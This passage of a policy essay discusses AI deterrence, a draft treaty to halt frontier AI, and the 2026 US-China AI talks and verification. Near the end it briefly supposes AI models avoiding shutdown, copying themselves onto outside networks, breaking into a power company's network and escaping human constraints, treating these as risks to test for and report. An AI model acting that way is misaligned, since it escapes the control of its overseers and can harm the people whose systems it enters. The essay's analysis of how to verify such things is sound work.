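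Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without their proposal. That is largely true, but a doctrine that makes such attacks seem legitimate could make leaders more willing to order them.

Hidden or protected projects would leave a rival with fewer ways to respond. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if secret sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. A leading state might move its chips underground or spread its training over many sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this would take a long time and put the state at a disadvantage in the race.

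Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument for the case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down in response. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25 per cent. These figures are personal guesses. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is similarly doubtful.

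Delaney also points out that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres far from cities and only moderately secure, so that rivals can watch and disable them with few deaths. Weak security would also help thieves. Two RAND proposals try to avoid relying on vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint.

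Seven months before the draft treaty, MIRI suggested moving the trigger back from AI research to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to see, and states would have much longer to respond.

### Lost benefits and limits on research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would prevent useful inventions as well as dangerous ones, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would allow exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety research, and would let people keep using existing models.

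Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require its members to give up much less. The cartel would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from markets. But the cartel would not stop a company from training a superintelligence for civilian customers.

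The freedom to use existing models also depends on when the halt begins. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously able to speed up AI research by much. If they could, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how developers trained it. Coding agents may already have brought the need for such monitoring closer. A later halt would preserve more benefits, because better models would exist, but would require more intrusive monitoring.

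Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited category. The draft's main precedent is the American rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. Nobody knows whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the case ended before the Supreme Court could rule.

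Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^22, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train it in four weeks instead of two years. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. A single discovery can also speed up progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have done by saving about two years of ordinary progress.

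They hope this research will be manageable to police because few people can do it. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small group with an entirely new method might need only common hardware. Scientists also cannot always know in advance whether an idea will make training cheaper. The technical body could keep revising what is banned, which would make the ban more accurate but leave researchers unsure what was legal.

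### Abuse of inspection

The draft would protect secrets in several ways. Inspectors at a training site could not remove data or storage devices, and the inspected state would have to approve the members of a challenge team. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

These protections conflict with other parts of the text. Article X requires the technical body to guard commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The Netherlands, for example, would have to let monitors into the factories that make the most advanced chip-making machines, knowing that both powers could see the results. Lighter checks at military sites would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but a government hiding a project would probably put it at one of those sites.

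A treaty that tracks scientists and supervises all large computers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. These would restrain the Council's officials more easily than they would restrain a member government that used the treaty as an excuse to watch its own researchers.

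### Nuclear-armed violators and falling compute needs

The draft has no separate procedure for a violator with nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that China would readily strike American soil, because it would fear retaliation, and an American president would have the same fear about striking China. The threat in Article XII is therefore less believable against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, than against weaker ones.

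Scher and colleagues mention some less violent ways to stop a violator. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them. But each government would have to trust its rival not to shut down its chips during an unrelated dispute.

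The treaty might still leave too little time to react, because chips and chip factories would remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states destroyed them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the hardware because people would lose so much without it, and they think good monitoring would give enough warning if governments were willing to act on it. They accept that this judgement depends on AI development still needing large amounts of compute, and that the balance could change if states wait.

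## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

The draft treaty would begin with an agreement between the United States and China. The leaders of the two countries met three times in 2026 and agreed only to keep talking about AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI, and neither government has announced any inspections or penalties.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says Beijing's account of the September 2026 summit echoes this agreement by affirming that people must keep AI under their control. The 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons and required little of either government, since neither seemed to want a machine to make that decision. It also left both free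 to use AI in missile warning systems or to advise the people who decide.

### A dialogue and an alert channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks a new AI dialogue among the meeting's most important results, but notes that only China had announced it as a formal outcome.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China most wanted to reopen the question of export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they were not up for discussion.

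Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American list has the same dialogue and channel but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI and not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list does not use it.

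Neither government has explained which incidents call for a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Officials have probably met only once for the dialogue. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the September talks as the first, which fits both governments' promise of a "next exchange" in or by November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's plans to compare, in November, ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised exchange.

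### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The two sides' accounts of the meeting differ more than their September lists do.

| Subject | American or press account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (May) | No matching statement | A formal result of the summit |
| AI dialogue (September) | "SI" dialogue, next exchange by November | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November |
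| Guardrails (November) | Agreement on "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control (November) | Human judgement in command, in Bessent's speech before the summit | AI always under human control |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the guardrails but does not describe them. It also reports that Trump and Xi talked about superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The reported guardrails are weak evidence of an agreement because neither article gives their text.

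The understanding on military decisions has a better source but a similar problem. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it in two ways. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other forbids only launching a major military operation without a human. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. Bessent also did not define involvement, which could mean approving every target or only switching a weapon on.

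Either rule would be very hard to verify, and Gubrud conceded this about a similar rule. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to face "severe political challenges". A public promise could still help officers who object to handing decisions to machines, and it could embarrass a government caught handing them over.

On 21 November a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

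The leaders also made little progress on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China, Russia and the United States promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but with no timetable or plans for arms control talks. Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

### What confidence-building measures can do

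Lonergan argues that the September agreements are not arms control, because they do not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and nobody will verify or enforce them. They are better understood as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, nonbinding steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. By this standard, the dialogue can succeed even if both countries keep developing AI as fast as they can. Schelling and Halperin's wider definition of arms control would include the agreements.

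Each government gives up only a little secrecy by admitting some failures to a rival, and in return it may hear about a dangerous system earlier. This helps explain why both accepted. Lonergan thinks they are also worried about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance, while noting that the politics and the technology are now different. The superpowers set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to the ship and not joining the war.

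The closest precedent for the AI channel is probably a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They specified roughly what they would report, which the US and China did not do in 2026.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a warning can achieve. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 30 per cent of attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

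(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent.

If no warning arrives, Chinese officials' estimate rises to about 82 per cent. A channel therefore makes silence more alarming, even though Washington might be silent only because the laboratory had not noticed or reported the break-in. A warning also helps only if the officials believe it. If they thought a cover story was as likely as an honest warning, a message would leave their estimate at 40 per cent. Sending computer logs with the warning would help, though the logs might expose how the laboratory works.

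Governments do not always use the channels they have. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 two days after the explosion, once a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the fallout. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The Joint Data Exchange Center, which Clinton and Putin agreed to set up in Moscow, never opened.

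Confidence-building can also lead to inspections. In 1975 the superpowers and 33 other states agreed to announce military exercises in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the figure to 13,000 and gave each other a limited right to send inspectors whom the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, four months before the superpowers signed the INF Treaty. But moving from announcements to inspections took 11 years, during which Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. This fits Vaynman's view that intrusive monitoring tends to follow upheaval inside a rival state.

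CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

### From a principle to a checkable claim

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. They draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify about the most advanced AI. They see verification as a way to make shared safety commitments more credible, which could widen the range of risks on which the countries cooperate.

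The paper first considers how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The examples below apply this step to the leaders' commitments and are not from the paper.

| Commitment | A claim someone could check | What the other side would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | The developer tested each model above an agreed size for attempts to avoid shutdown | Test records, and the chance to repeat some tests |
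| Humans take part in military decisions | Two officers have to enter codes before a missile can launch | Details of the command system, which neither side is likely to show |
| Each side reports serious incidents | A government reports within 24 hours when a model copies itself onto outside networks | Company logs, and its own monitoring of networks |

The first claim looks the most promising because the evidence mostly concerns companies' products, not weapons. The second is more important for preventing nuclear war, but the evidence for it would help an enemy attack the command system.

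Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the monitoring methods described earlier, audits and staff interviews fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and secure chips under infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. A mathematical proof would expose a forged record that an auditor can miss, but it can't reveal anything about a data centre that nobody has declared.

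The paper says the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It does not recommend a ready-made inspection system, but it examines how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

Such joint research has a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and track nuclear material, and demonstrated some of them in Beijing in 1998. The exchanges ended the following year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Joint work on AI verification could draw the same kind of accusation, even if the research went well.

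The Carnegie Endowment suggests a smaller first step, in which the two governments share how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks between experts. A detailed test for the ability to design a pathogen could show someone what to attempt, but the governments could probably describe how they run and score tests without exchanging the most dangerous questions.

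### Chips, distillation and distrust

Trump has been reluctant to accept rules that might slow American companies, and in September he opposed new guardrails to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he went further in Shenzhen, opposing global rules that he said could constrain AI. The two countries could still reach a deal, but his position makes it harder to build one through the United Nations, whose role in governing AI was already a point of disagreement in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

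Chip controls are a more direct obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the company's second tier, and that China was ordering few while it tried to build its own.

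Relaxing the controls is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for inspections, but Greer kept them out of the September talks. The controls also make chips harder to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, mention a criminal case in Singapore in which sellers of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were allegedly misled about where the servers were going. A full register of chips might require Chinese companies to admit that they had bought some illegally. Chips that China makes itself would leave fewer foreign sales records.

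China has proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but exempt technology that is already public. If the final rules are broad, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to place a model in a jointly run testing centre abroad.

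The two governments also disagree about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). This dispute matters for safety testing because testers question a model to learn about it, and the questions and answers could be used to train another model. A treaty would probably have to limit how many questions testers ask and who keeps the answers.

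Suspicion of spying adds to these problems. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the matter, but the scandal is unlikely to make Congress more willing to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. The talks also depend on wider relations. Trade officials led the September discussions on AI, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

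### Whether China would keep an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg, whose paper NIPP published in July, think the United States should refuse any AI arms control agreement with China. They believe China wants one because it expects to cheat while American courts and officials make American companies obey, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

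They also doubt that inspection could work, because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email with no change in the equipment that an inspector could see. They cite the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology and sometimes ended up aiding weapons programmes. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

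Dodge and Hochberg's concern about unequal enforcement is reasonable, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. But that treaty had no inspectors, and Baker found a much better record under the missile treaties that did. American promises are also less self-enforcing than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, since American law lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections.

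Their objection to inspection is also in tension with their alternative to it. They say nobody can usefully inspect or cap computing power, yet they want Washington to control chips in warehouses, cloud services and machines already in use around the world. If officials could track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could use much of the same information to check compliance with a limit on training. However, export controls can work with more leakage than a ban on superintelligence could, and they do not need Beijing's consent.

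Dodge and Hochberg's argument is directed at limits on AI, so it is weaker against an incident channel, which would slow neither country. It applies better to exchanges on testing, since a rival could learn something useful from them.

There are signs that the Chinese leadership takes the danger seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

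Because *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign diplomats would be. But warnings about AI could also help China argue for rules that would slow the United States, and the essay does not commit the government to anything. Lonergan also notes that Beijing sees AI as a threat to the party's hold on power as well as to international security. Such a government might want strict control of AI at home without wanting foreigners to check it.

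Shared concern about accidents may not be enough for intrusive verification. In War on the Rocks, Daley gives three conditions under which both countries might want to declare their large training runs and let monitors check them. Both would have to expect AI development to continue. Neither could believe that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. And each would have to think that scrambling to respond to a rival's surprise would harm it more than hiding its own work would help it. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins is hard to reconcile with the second condition. Lonergan points out that China's current economic plan also aims for leadership in science and technology, though that does not mean Beijing expects a monopoly.
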